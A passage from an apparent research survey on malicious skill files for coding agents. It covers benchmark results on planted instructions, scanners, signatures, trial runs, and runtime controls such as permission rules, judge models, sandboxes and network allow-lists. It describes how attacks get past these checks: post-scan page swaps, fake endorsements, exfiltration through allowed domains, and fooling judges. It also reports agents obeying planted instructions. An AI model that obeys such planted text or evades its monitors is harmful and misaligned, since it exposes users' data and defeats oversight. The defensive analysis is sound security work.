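One objection to the shared-form argument is that the model could judge an instruction by whose interests it serves, which Phan calls the beneficiary test. The test came from Phan's earlier experiments, in which the models that resisted harmful instructions in documents did so by considering who would gain from them. Because it depends on purpose, the test could distinguish a rule to check a file for tampering, which helps the user, from a rule to slant a report, which harms them, even though both have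 the same form.

However, an instruction can include a false claim about who benefits. One of Phan's test documents presented hiding conflicts of interest as a way to protect readers from unverified claims, and some models accepted this and complied. A model with better judgement would see that hiding a conflict of interest doesn't protect readers, but Phan observes that such a model already resists injections without being told to apply the test. Even a model with good judgement couldn't use it to work out who runs the backup server.

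Models may also fail to use judgement they have. In Phan's experiments, twelve model configurations obeyed harmful documents when asked for a summary, and all twelve did better when asked how trustworthy the document was. Explicit warnings were less dependable, and stronger ones sometimes made the results worse. With so few runs, these results are only suggestive. But a person using a skill normally asks for a piece of work rather than an assessment of the skill, and that is closer to the summary requests, where the models did badly.

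Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, looked for signs of such judgement in 5,629 runs with malicious skills and found that the agents explicitly recognised a danger in 1.99% of them. Gemini CLI complied with the harmful command in about 96% of its runs and Qwen Code in 72% to 74%. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the command or mentioned it without acting on it. The Qwen figure is less certain because the three language models that scored the runs agreed about Qwen no more often than chance would predict.

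### Does source ranking already supply the outside signal?

The other objection is that a trained ranking already provides what the fourth step requires. The harness, not the text's author, decides whether a piece of text enters as a system prompt, a user's request or a tool result, and training teaches the model to treat these differently.

This objection has some merit in the case of a hostile document. If the harness ranked installed skills above the PDFs and web pages that the agent opens, the model could follow a skill's instructions and ignore a document's, even though they look the same. How well that worked would depend on the model's training.

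Ranking protects much less against a malicious skill, which enters by the same route as an honest one and gets the same rank. The model may ignore useful skills if that rank is low, but a high rank gives the attacker's instructions more authority. Some of the attacker's text may also reach the top of the ranking, because the harness puts each skill's description in the system prompt. Schmotz and colleagues tested three models that also had a warning in their system prompt. Attacks succeeded 26.1% of the time when the attacker controlled only text in the skill's body, and 43.7% when the attacker also controlled a sentence in the description. They advise anyone checking skills to pay particular attention to the description.

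The ranking is also only learned behaviour, and other features of the text can override it. Phan cites Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), who found that models infer a text's role from how it is written rather than where it came from. Phan also cites Waqas and colleagues (2026), who tested eleven models and found that they complied 31.4% of the time with confident but misleading statements in tool results, which should have had little authority under a strict ranking.

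Part of Phan's solution has the same weakness. Phan suggests that the platform tell the model when it has verified a skill, so that the model can treat the skill's instructions as authoritative. The verification would happen outside the model, but the model would still have to weigh the message correctly. Phan also proposes that the platform itself refuse unverified skills, which avoids this weakness.

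### How much a written policy helps

*Skill-Inject* is a benchmark that tests how agents respond to a harmful instruction planted in an otherwise useful skill. It has 23 skills and 202 test cases, each pairing a planted instruction with an ordinary task. In 76 cases the instruction is plainly harmful, such as deleting the user's files. In the other 126 it is contextual, like the backup example, and could be right or wrong depending on what the user's organisation allows. Schmotz and colleagues ran the tests on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, mostly with models from 2025.

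The paper compares three system prompts for the contextual instructions: one with no relevant policy, one with a policy permitting the action and one with a policy forbidding it. With no policy, the agents carried out between 41.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the instructions. The upper figure is close to the paper's headline figure of up to 80%. Not all of these cases count as failures, because an agent without a policy may reasonably follow an instruction to make a backup.

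The forbidding policy gives a fairer test. Schmotz and colleagues report averages for three models, GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.1-mini and Claude Opus 4.5:

| Policy in the system prompt | Planted instructions carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8% |
| Action forbidden | 26.1% |
| Action permitted | 43.1% |

Forbidding the action prevented about 44% of the cases that occurred without a policy. The effect varied by model, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max hardly responded.

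The planted instructions were the same in the last two rows, so a model that applied the policies perfectly would have carried out all of them when permitted and none when forbidden, a difference of 100 percentage points. The actual difference was 17 points. The policies gave the models the missing fact from a source the attacker didn't control, but the models made little use of it.

In practice, a written policy may help even less than this, because Schmotz and colleagues knew what each planted instruction was when they wrote a policy for it. A company has to write its rules before it knows what a malicious skill will ask for. Newer models may, however, follow policies better than these did.

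Size and general ability were poor predictors of whether a model would carry out the plainly harmful instructions. Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models tested, carried out 8.5% of them, compared with 15.9% for Opus 4.5 and 46.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini had the highest rate, at 68.3%.

Attackers can also try more than once. In a test that allowed five varied attempts per instruction, 19.4% of instructions succeeded against Haiku at least once. If attempts were independent, Haiku's single-attempt rate of 8.5% would imply about 36%. The two tests used different sets of instructions, but the gap suggests that Haiku refuses some instructions consistently. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded much more often, at 62.2% with one attempt and 83.3% with five.

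Written rules also can't help with content that the model doesn't read. Contextual attacks succeeded 71.8% of the time when the harmful part was in a script and 53.8% when it was in SKILL.md, and in many cases the model had run the script without reading it.

How much a warning interferes with ordinary work is harder to measure on this benchmark. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) reports that in 39 of 139 cases, a successful attack can destroy the files needed to judge whether the agent finished the user's task, so it scored task success only on the other 100.

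### How much a security skill helps

Wu and colleagues tested much longer written rules. They had a language model write security skills of up to 10,000 characters from either a collection of known attacks or records of runs in which an unprotected agent complied with a harmful request. Each skill starts with a fixed instruction to refuse harmful requests outright instead of carrying out a cleaned-up version. They tested six models with these skills loaded on RedCode, a benchmark of harmful requests to coding agents. Half of the cases were used to write the skills and the other half to test them.

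Without a security skill, 67.4% of the requests to carry out harmful actions succeeded. The skills reduced this by different amounts, depending on how many kinds of threat each one had to cover:

| What one security skill covers | Success rate, skill written from known attacks | Success rate, skill written from recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| All threat classes | 43.6% | 40.1% |
| A group of related classes | 36.2% | 35.4% |
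| A single class | 14.5% | 10.1% |

The figures in the bottom row apply only if the defender knows in advance which class of threat the agent will face, since nothing chooses a skill during the session. For a general-purpose agent, the top row is the relevant one. Its figures are close to the 42.7% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens requests. General skills also gave some protection against threats they had not been written for. When the researchers left a class of attack out of the source material, attacks of that class succeeded 43.9% of the time against DeepSeek V3.2, compared with 79.0% with no skill.

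Part of the gap between broad and narrow skills came from how Wu and colleagues condensed the rules. When they pasted together the skills for the classes in a group and cut the result to the usual length, the success rate fell from 36.2% to 26.5%. They attribute the drop to the concrete rules that survive pasting, such as those naming a dangerous tool or file path. This finding is useful for anyone writing a security skill by hand.

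With the general skill, the average attack success rate was 40.1% across all six models, but 46.7% without GPT-oss-120B. Only 7.4% of attacks succeeded against that model, though it refused just 0.1% of the requests. In nearly all the other cases, it tried to carry out the request and failed. A failed attempt prevents the harm, but it doesn't show that the model was following the rules, and whatever made it fail could also spoil legitimate work.

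Wu and colleagues counted refusals on 731 ordinary programming requests but did not measure whether the agents could still complete legitimate tasks. Skills written from known attacks led to refusals on safety grounds for at most 0.14% of requests on average. Skills written from recorded failures were less predictable, and one made Qwen3-Coder-Next refuse 16.3% of the requests.

These results don't show how well a security skill would protect against a malicious skill. RedCode tests agents on harmful requests, and Wu and colleagues make no claim about instructions planted in documents or project files. The six models didn't include Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's flagship models. Still, the experiments show that a page or two of rules can change what an agent does. Each skill cost roughly $0.10 to $0.50 to generate.

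The protection was weaker when the wording of the requests changed. Under one set of rewordings that the skills had not been written for, attacks on agents with the general skill based on recorded failures succeeded 47.8% of the time, up from 40.1%. These rewordings were fixed in advance and not adapted to the skill. According to Phan, adaptive attacks used in October 2025 by Nasr and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past all 12 published defences they tested, most of them more than 90% of the time. A developer estimating how well layered defences would resist a determined attacker should therefore assume that written rules add little or no protection, even if they stop a third of the attacks in a fixed benchmark.

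## Checks made before a skill runs

Registries, employers and users can check a skill before any agent loads it. These checks don't depend on the acting model's compliance if software outside the model runs them and blocks skills that fail. Some checks establish where a skill came from, and others look for harmful content. The best scanners catch more than 90% of the malicious skills in current benchmarks, but a check covers only what the skill contained at the time, and agents often run something other than what was checked.

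### What a hash, a signature and a registry record prove

A matching hash shows that the downloaded files are identical to those used to calculate the expected value. It doesn't show who wrote them, and it proves little if the expected value came in the same package, as it does with Phan's hash manifest.

A digital signature links the files to whoever holds a secret key:

1. The author generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
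2. To release a skill, the author calculates its hash and uses the private key to produce a signature for that hash.
3. The user's software calculates the hash of the files it has downloaded.
4. The software uses the public key to check that the signature belongs to this hash.

A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly these files. Anyone who steals the key can therefore produce valid signatures. Old signatures also stay valid after an author fixes a security flaw, so an attacker can pass off the vulnerable version as the current one. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) lists this attack, called version rollback, among those a registry should expect.

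A registry's record fills some of these gaps. It can show which account published a skill, which public key belongs to that account and which version is newest. Software that checks the record can then reject an outdated version or a signature made with a key that isn't the publisher's. But the record is only as reliable as the registry's identity checks, and ClawHub's were once minimal.

None of these checks shows that a skill's author is honest. Someone who writes a skill to steal passwords can sign it and publish it under a verified name. Knowing the publisher is more useful after someone catches one bad skill, because the registry can then remove that publisher's other skills. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 real malicious skills collected for *MalSkillBench*, so banning both would have removed 81% of the collection.

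False claims of origin in a skill's description can also mislead agents. Badhe and Tiwari had a model choose among five skills for each request in a series. It picked a malicious skill 9.9% of the time when the description was ordinary, and 45.6% of the time when the description included invented endorsements such as "Official Skill". Removing such claims before the model read the descriptions reduced the second figure to 8.7%. The paper names two Gemini models for this experiment, so it is unclear which one produced the results.

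### How far origin checks go

The experiment is part of SkillSec-Eval, a framework that Badhe and Tiwari built around 327 benign skills from a public repository. They divide a skill's life into six stages: authoring, storage, retrieval, selection, execution and evolution (later updates). The framework covers every stage except authoring, which happens before a registry receives the skill.

One test of a registry's admission checks used six kinds of malicious skill. Three had a fault in the package: a missing signature, files altered after signing, or an old version presented as current. The other three were packaged correctly but had excessive permissions, a misleading description or hidden instructions.

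| Checks before admission | Malicious skills admitted | Benign skills rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures, hashes, versions, permissions and pattern rules | 52.9% | 0% |
| A language model that compares the instructions, description and permissions | 42.9% | 20.0% |
| Both | 7.9% | 20.0% |

The result in the top row is close to what one would expect if the fixed checks caught the faulty packages and missed nearly everything else. If the fixed checks and the model's checks had missed skills independently, together they would have admitted about 23% (0.529 × 0.429). They admitted fewer because each caught many of the skills that the other missed.

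The drawback was that the registry rejected one benign skill in five. The 7.9% also depends on the mix of attacks, which Badhe and Tiwari generated themselves. The fixed checks would help less in a registry that receives mostly well-packaged malicious skills than they did in this test.

### Three ways to scan a skill

The simplest scanners search a skill's files for patterns that often appear in attacks, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it. They are fast and give the same result every time, and text in the skill cannot override a match. But they only catch attacks whose patterns someone anticipated and whose danger is visible in the wording. A deployment tool and a password stealer may both read a key and contact a server, so that pattern alone doesn't distinguish them.

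Other scanners use a language model to judge whether a skill's behaviour fits its purpose. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs on a small local model. Ordinary programs first list the skill's sensitive operations. The model then infers from SKILL.md what the skill should need, and judges whether the operations make sense. Network access, for example, would be normal for a deployment skill but odd for one that formats documents. The weakness is that the skill's author writes SKILL.md, so a malicious author supplies the standard by which the model judges the skill.

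That author can also include text telling the scanner to report the skill as safe. Like a judge model, a model-based scanner works only if its model follows the scanner's instructions and not the skill's. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that tells its reviewing model to treat the skill as untrusted and gives it no tools, so a hijacked reviewer can't run commands or open files. The reviewer can add warnings to those from the fixed checks but can't remove any. However, a later step uses a model to accept or reject the warnings, and hostile text might still influence that decision.

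In a trial run, sometimes called detonation, a tester has an agent use the skill in an isolated environment and monitors what happens, as Liu and colleagues did in their second survey. The method is older than AI agents, and *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a 2020 study that ran 30,801 voice-assistant skills this way. A trial run can reveal harmful behaviour without relying on the tester to recognise suspicious wording, but only if the behaviour occurs during the trial.

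### What the scanners catch

*MalSkillBench*, published in June 2026, compares nine scanners in 12 configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. Of the malicious skills, 703 were found on ClawHub, 27 came from the scanners' own test files, and 3,214 were generated by a language model. The researchers ran each generated skill in a monitored container and kept it only if the recorded activity or a second model confirmed the intended attack. The benign skills are ClawHub's most downloaded, which attackers like to imitate.

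| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full mode) | Rules and a model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (with a model) | Rules and a model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | A model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (static) | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

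Scanners that use a model catch far more malicious skills than rule-based scanners do, but they also flag many benign skills that install software or ask for passwords. One rule-based scanner not in the table, SkillScan-Security, caught 84.0% of malicious skills, but it also flagged 63.6% of benign ones.

False alarms matter because malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry scans 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious, the minimum rate of 0.16% that Liu and colleagues found. At the rates above, Sentry's scanner would catch 157 of them but also flag about 23,400 honest skills, so only one alarm in 150 would be real. VirusTotal would raise about 100 false alarms but catch only 35 of the 160. A registry could use Sentry's scanner to choose which skills to examine more closely, but it couldn't automatically block everything the scanner flags.

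Attacks written purely as instructions are harder for most scanners to find. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of attacks in instructions. It found just 35.8% of the skills that slip biased or false content into the agent's work, which is the kind of tampering Phan feared. Sentry's full mode still caught 97.6% of instruction attacks. (The abstract of *MalSkillBench* says the strongest scanner "collapses" on them, but the results in the paper don't bear this out.)

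Tests on real malicious skills alone can be misleading too. VirusTotal detected 21.6% of the full set but 87.9% of the 703 skills from ClawHub, because most of those deliver conventional malware that antivirus engines recognize. It detected 9.1% of the 33 skills that stole credentials. A registry that chose its scanner based on recent attacks might be poorly prepared for a different campaign.

The researchers also tried general prompt-injection filters. Attention Tracker flagged all 7,944 skills, and DataSentinel flagged all but 33. Based on the shared-form argument, we would expect this from a filter that reacts to any instructions, since every skill contains them. Llama Guard 3 flagged too few, catching only 12.9% of the malicious skills.

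Newer scanners have better reported results. On a balanced sample of 1,000 skills from the same benchmark, Gandhi and colleagues report figures that imply about 91% of malicious skills were caught and 1% of benign ones were flagged. At those rates, roughly one alarm in nine would be real in the registry example. But they ran this test themselves on a benchmark that was already public, and performance on familiar benchmarks may not carry over to other skills. Ou and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The scores were 0.905 on *MalSkillBench* and 0.807 on a collection of confirmed malicious skills from real marketplaces.

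### What trial runs catch, and why they miss

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SkillDetonate, a system that tests skills in a trial run. When the agent or a script opens a sensitive file, such as one holding a login key, the system supplies a marker instead of the real contents. It then follows the marker through files, programs and the agent's own text. The system flags a skill if marked data is heading for an unapproved network address, or if the skill writes outside permitted folders or runs programs from untrusted sources.

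Tracking data flow reduces false alarms. Without it, the system flagged 16% of benign skills instead of 2%, while its detection rate hardly changed. Many benign skills open a sensitive file or use the network, so the system flags possible theft only when data from the file is sent over the network.

SkillDetonate detected 96.7% of attacks in a synthetic benchmark, averaged over three versions of each of 150 malicious skills. Its 2% false-alarm rate represents three alarms in 150 tests, which covered three versions of each of only 50 benign skills. That rate is therefore much less certain than the rates in *MalSkillBench*, which come from 4,000 skills.

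The detection rate on real malicious skills was 87.3%. Ji and colleagues tested 622 of the 703 from *MalSkillBench*, excluding those whose effects they couldn't reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. Counting the excluded skills as misses would lower the rate to about 77%. They also found that disguising malicious skills can get them past most scanners that only read files, but made little difference to trial runs.

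Most of the misses on real skills happened because the test agent read the malicious instruction and didn't carry it out. Model compliance has the opposite effect here from the one it has in a written warning. The skill passes because a cautious test agent ignores the attack, and then a more obedient agent on a user's machine carries it out. Ji and colleagues suggest training a special agent that follows every instruction during tests. The remaining misses had causes such as an offline attacker's server, an account the tester hadn't set up, or the 15-minute time limit.

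A suspicious result from a trial run is therefore much more informative than a clean one. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which describes another trial-run system, warns that one run doesn't cover everything a skill might do and that seeing nothing malicious isn't enough to call the skill benign. For example, the dormant triggers that Liu and colleagues found did not fire during the test.

Trial runs are also slow. SkillDetonate took an average of 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 for Cisco's static scanner, so 100,000 skills would occupy one machine for about 177 days. Researchers, including Liu and colleagues, have usually saved time by running only the skills that a faster scan marked as suspicious. Trials then can't catch anything the scan missed, because those skills are never run. *Beyond Maliciousness* avoids this problem by selecting skills for trial without any prior sign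 of risk.

### When the content changes after the check

In June 2026 a security firm called AIR showed that a skill can pass security scans and still be unsafe. According to The Hacker News (2026), the firm published a skill that told the agent to install a software kit by following the documentation at a web address AIR controlled. The address at first led to the genuine documentation, and the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those used by the skills.sh registry. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script.

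The script was harmless and only sent the user's email address to AIR, which used the addresses to count the agents it had reached. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports AIR's claim that it reached roughly 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. The weakness AIR exploited doesn't depend on the exact count. The skill's files never changed, so every later hash check would have passed and a signature would have stayed valid.

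A real campaign on skills.sh used a different method. Attackers copied genuine skills under similar names, waited for downloads to build up and then made the copies malicious, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. The security company Zenity announced its findings in August 2026. Archived pages in Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* show the skills on the registry's trending list on July 11, and they were still there when the researchers noticed them on August 1. The researchers saw the skills collect credentials in trial runs.

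One family of these skills displayed more than 1.7 million installations, and is probably the campaign behind the figure that Li and colleagues cite. Zenity stresses that this number is a total of downloads, not of separate victims; one person or automated system can install the same skill many times. Zenity also has a commercial interest, because it announced the findings together with its own trial-run service (Zenity, 2026). Vercel, which runs the registry, and Microsoft have removed the malicious skills, but users still have to delete their own copies, as TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes.

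A stored hash would help in one of these cases and not the other:

| What changes after the check | Would a stored hash of the skill expose it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's own files, as on skills.sh | Yes, if software compares it before each run | Scanning every new version |
| A web page the skill tells the agent to follow, as in AIR's test | No | Putting the instructions inside the package, where scanners can read them |
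| A library with no fixed version | No | Fixing the version and storing its hash too |
| A document the user asks the agent to open | No | Protections that act during the task |

Ji and colleagues propose recording a skill's hash when a scanner clears it and checking the skill against that hash before every run. The harness would have to make the comparison, and skills that update themselves would stop working. People who stay on an approved version may also miss security fixes.

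Badhe and Tiwari instead treat each update as a new submission that must pass every check again. This closes the gap the skills.sh attackers used, provided the checks detect the malicious version. But if their model-based check rejected legitimate updates as often as it rejected legitimate skills, it would block one legitimate update in five, including some that fix vulnerabilities.

### Skills that are harmful only in combination

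Even a perfect check of every skill would leave a gap, because two skills that are harmless alone can cause harm together. Gandhi and colleagues call this a composite vulnerability. In their example, a backup skill copies the user's login keys into a shared folder, and a debugging skill by another author uploads recent files from that folder to a public website, treating them as error logs. A hostile web page could prompt the agent to run one after the other, which would make the keys public without anyone having altered either skill.

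A registry can't easily check for this, since it has no record of what else a user has installed. The number of combinations also grows quickly with each added skill. Someone with 20 skills has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three.

Gandhi and colleagues' scanner examines a new skill together with those already installed. It looks for files, settings and other information that could pass from one skill to another, and checks whether untrusted text could reach a sensitive operation or private data could leak. They tested it on 1,325 sets of skills, about half of them risky, from an adapted benchmark called SCR-Bench. The scanner found 99.6% of the risky sets, and 98.7% of its alarms were correct.

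Much of that performance comes from a language model. In a separate test on part of the benchmark, fixed rules found 146 of 267 risky sets (54.7%) with no false alarms. Adding connections proposed by a model raised this to 99.2%. Many links between skills exist only in the instructions, where one skill's output is the kind of input another skill needs, and rules that look for a shared file don't detect them.

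The scanner also found two composite vulnerabilities among 1,587 skills from the most popular GitHub repositories that contain skills. One combined a skill that retrieves past conversations with a skill that sends Slack messages. The other involved a feed monitor and a diagnostic skill that could disclose login tokens. The researchers confirmed both with working attacks. These cases show that the problem exists outside benchmarks, but not how often users face it, which depends on the skills they install together.

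Gandhi and colleagues tried to repair these two vulnerabilities and 53 others they had found in individual skills. Their repairs replaced a skill, edited it or tightened the agent's permissions. In 47 of the 55 cases, the repair stopped the attack in all three trials and the skill still did its job. They classed an edit as a partial repair if it only told the agent to ask for confirmation, because injected text might persuade the agent not to ask.

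## Limits enforced while a skill runs

Suppose a skill for writing sales reports contains a planted instruction to back up a file of customer records to an outside server. The scan at installation missed the instruction, and the model has followed it by asking the harness to run a command that uploads the file. Six kinds of control could still stop the upload without relying on the model's compliance.

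| Control | What it inspects | What it ignores | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rule | The tool's name and the text of the command | What a program does after it starts | Correct parsing, and rules that cover every wording |
| Judge | The proposed action and part of the conversation | Anything the harness leaves out, such as a script's contents | A second model's verdict |
| Operating-system sandbox | A running command's attempts to open files or connections | The purpose of any access it permits | Sound isolation and correct configuration |
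| Network allow-list | The name of the destination | The data, and whose account receives it | Correct configuration, and no other route out |
| Credential proxy | Requests that need a password or key | Whether the request is legitimate | No other copies of the key within the agent's reach |
| Output filter | Text that the model produces | Reworded or encoded secrets, and data that scripts send | Exact matching against a complete list |

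### Permission rules

Claude Code first compares the request with its permission rules. Deny rules block an action, ask rules prompt the user for approval, and allow rules permit it. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, deny rules take precedence if several rules match.

The rules apply to the text of a command before it runs. A rule that denies curl, a common program for transferring data, would stop the upload if the command named curl. It wouldn't stop a Python script in the skill from uploading the file, because the command would contain only the script's name. Similarly, a rule against reading the customer file covers Claude's file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading files, but not a script that opens the file itself.

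Claude Code splits a chain of commands and checks each part, so a rule that allows one harmless command doesn't cover another attached to it. Rules about a command's arguments are less reliable. Anthropic's example is a rule meant to match curl only when it contacts GitHub, which fails to match if the address starts with "https" instead of "http" or has an extra space before it. A failed match usually just causes an unnecessary prompt if the rule was meant to allow the command, but if the rule was meant to deny it, the command continues to the next control.

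According to OpenAI, Codex also has rules that allow, prompt for or forbid commands outside its sandbox, depending on how the commands begin. Such rules are easy to make too broad. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic had allowed every command starting with "python", which would include the command that runs the malicious script.

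### Judges

If no rule settles whether to allow the upload, a judge may review it. In Claude Code's auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, the judge reviews most actions other than reading files and editing files in the working folder. Anthropic says auto mode blocks sending sensitive data to outside addresses by default. Users can override some blocks, but only if their approval names the specific action and what makes it dangerous. Data theft is in a stricter category that the judge is designed never to approve, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

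A broad allow rule would let the upload skip this review. While auto mode is on, Claude Code therefore suspends rules known to let arbitrary code run, such as one allowing any Python command. Anthropic concedes that any list of such rules "will inevitably be incomplete".

The judge receives the user's messages, CLAUDE.md and most of the agent's tool requests. Claude Code removes the results of those requests so that hostile text in a web page or document can't reach the judge directly. But if the upload code is in a script that came with the skill, the judge would probably receive the command that runs the script, not the script itself. Anthropic now runs many of these reviews on its own servers, and documents the removal of tool results only for requests that Claude Code sends.

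Claude Code blocks the action if the judge gives no verdict. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. The judge also takes account of limits the user sets in conversation, such as "don't push". Those limits can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

Codex's optional judge, Auto-review, covers less. It reviews actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, mainly requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the judge. The judge approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. By default, Codex's sandbox has no network access, so the customer upload would need review. If the user had turned on unrestricted network access, the upload could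 run inside the sandbox without review.

In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review denied 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. It denied 90.2% when the tests included other harms, such as deleting files, although Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not serious. Auto-review also denied 90.3% of cases in which the agent had gone too far on its own initiative.

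Anthropic reports that its judge blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) in one study. In another, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the judge and shared its successful attacks so that Anthropic could strengthen it. The share of attacks that the judge missed fell from 12% to 7%. The companies ran or commissioned all of these tests and used different cases, so the figures don't show which judge is better.

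Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test complete agents with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09%, or about two attempts in 2,160, succeeded without it. Because the models resisted nearly every attack on their own, the test provides little evidence about the judge. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often, 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 69%. This comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect, because full access also removes the sandbox. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

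OpenAI's human and automated testers have misled Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems ever to provide firm guarantees. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox applies limits while a command is running. The operating system checks the files and connections that the program tries to open, so the same limits apply to a script that hides an upload and a command that names curl. Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.

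Anthropic leaves Claude Code's sandbox off by default, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default, with no network access and permission to write only in the current workspace.

No sandbox could reasonably stop the skill from reading the customer file, because the skill needs those records for the sales report. Claude Code's sandbox also lets commands read most of the computer by default, including files that hold passwords and keys. The limit on network connections would stop the upload.

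The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's built-in file and web tools run outside it, as do hooks and local tool servers, which connect the agent to other applications, so an upload through one of these tools would bypass the sandbox. Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine to put everything behind one boundary. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also recommends isolated machines for running code that agents write, with separate machines for users who mustn't share data.

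Claude Code's sandbox also stops commands from editing its settings files or the project's skills folder. Otherwise, a malicious script could give itself more permissions or plant instructions in another skill.

A command that fails inside the sandbox can still leave it, because Claude may ask to run it again outside. The user decides in manual mode and the judge decides in auto mode, but in the mode that bypasses permissions it runs without approval. An allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry, so a user who allowed curl to avoid repeated prompts could have let the upload out of the sandbox without realising it. Administrators can turn these retries off.

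Sandboxes also depend on the software that isolates the program. On an ordinary system, a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, might let a program escape. The healthcare architecture in *Caging the Agents* uses gVisor, which handles a container's requests to the operating system in a separate layer instead of passing them straight to the host's kernel. Maiti estimates that this adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for a model's response, and slows file reads by 20% to 40%. Maiti describes the slowdown as acceptable because the agents spend most of their time waiting for the model.

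### Network allow-lists

Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can't connect directly to the internet. Their traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each destination against a list of permitted ones. The list is empty at first, so the attacker's server won't be on it.

When a command needs to connect to an unlisted destination, Claude Code's response depends on its settings. In manual mode, it asks the user. In auto mode, Claude states which destinations the command needs, and the judge reviews them along with the command. If the judge approves, Claude Code opens those destinations for that command only. The mode that bypasses permissions lets commands connect anywhere the user hasn't explicitly blocked, unless someone has locked the list. A strict setting refuses all unlisted destinations in every mode.

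An attacker can get around the list by using a service already on it. If the company permits github.com, the agent could follow the planted instruction and send the records to the attacker's GitHub account. The proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so it can't check the file or the account. Anthropic therefore warns about permitting broad domains. It also warns that a program may be able to disguise its destination, since the proxy relies on the domain name the program gives.

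Maiti's allow-lists have the same weakness. Research agents may contact GitHub, and operations agents may contact Slack and Telegram, because they need these services for their work. But an allow-list that names only the service doesn't distinguish the company's account from an attacker's.

In Codex, turning on network access lets commands connect to any address unless the user also enables network_proxy, a separate feature that enforces the allow-list. Enabling only network_proxy leaves the network off. OpenAI explains both combinations, but a user who has written a list of permitted domains could easily assume that Codex is applying it.

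### Credential proxies

Stolen keys can cause more lasting harm than a single stolen file, because an attacker can keep using them from another machine. A credential proxy like Maiti's prevents this by running outside the agent's environment and adding the keys to requests there. Anthropic also describes this design.

Claude Code can hide keys from commands in its sandbox. A command gets a placeholder, and the network proxy substitutes the real key when a request goes to an approved destination. If a malicious script sends the placeholder to an attacker's server, the attacker can't use it. The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex takes a simpler approach. It makes secrets available while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts.

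None of this protects the customer records, because they aren't a credential. If the planted instruction told the agent to copy the records to a public folder in the company's own cloud account, the proxy could even help the upload succeed, since it would add the company's key to the request. Maiti's proxy also limits the size and number of requests, which might stop a large file but not a small one.

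The protection covers only the keys that somebody has listed, and Claude Code has no built-in list. Unless the user names destinations for a key, the proxy adds the key to suitable requests to any permitted domain. A user can also mask just the secret part of a file by describing its pattern, but if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux leaves the real file readable by default.

The proxy also fails to protect a key if other copies of it exist. Before the healthcare company moved to its new architecture, a security audit found 12 keys in one agent's startup file. On two of the nine machines, any program could read the file holding the agent's credentials. Maiti reports that the company fixed these problems the same day, though some less serious findings about scattered credentials were still open.

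### Output filters and the April 2026 evaluation

An output filter checks what the model writes against a list of strings that must not be disclosed, and blocks any output that contains one. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), this was the only defence tested that never leaked.

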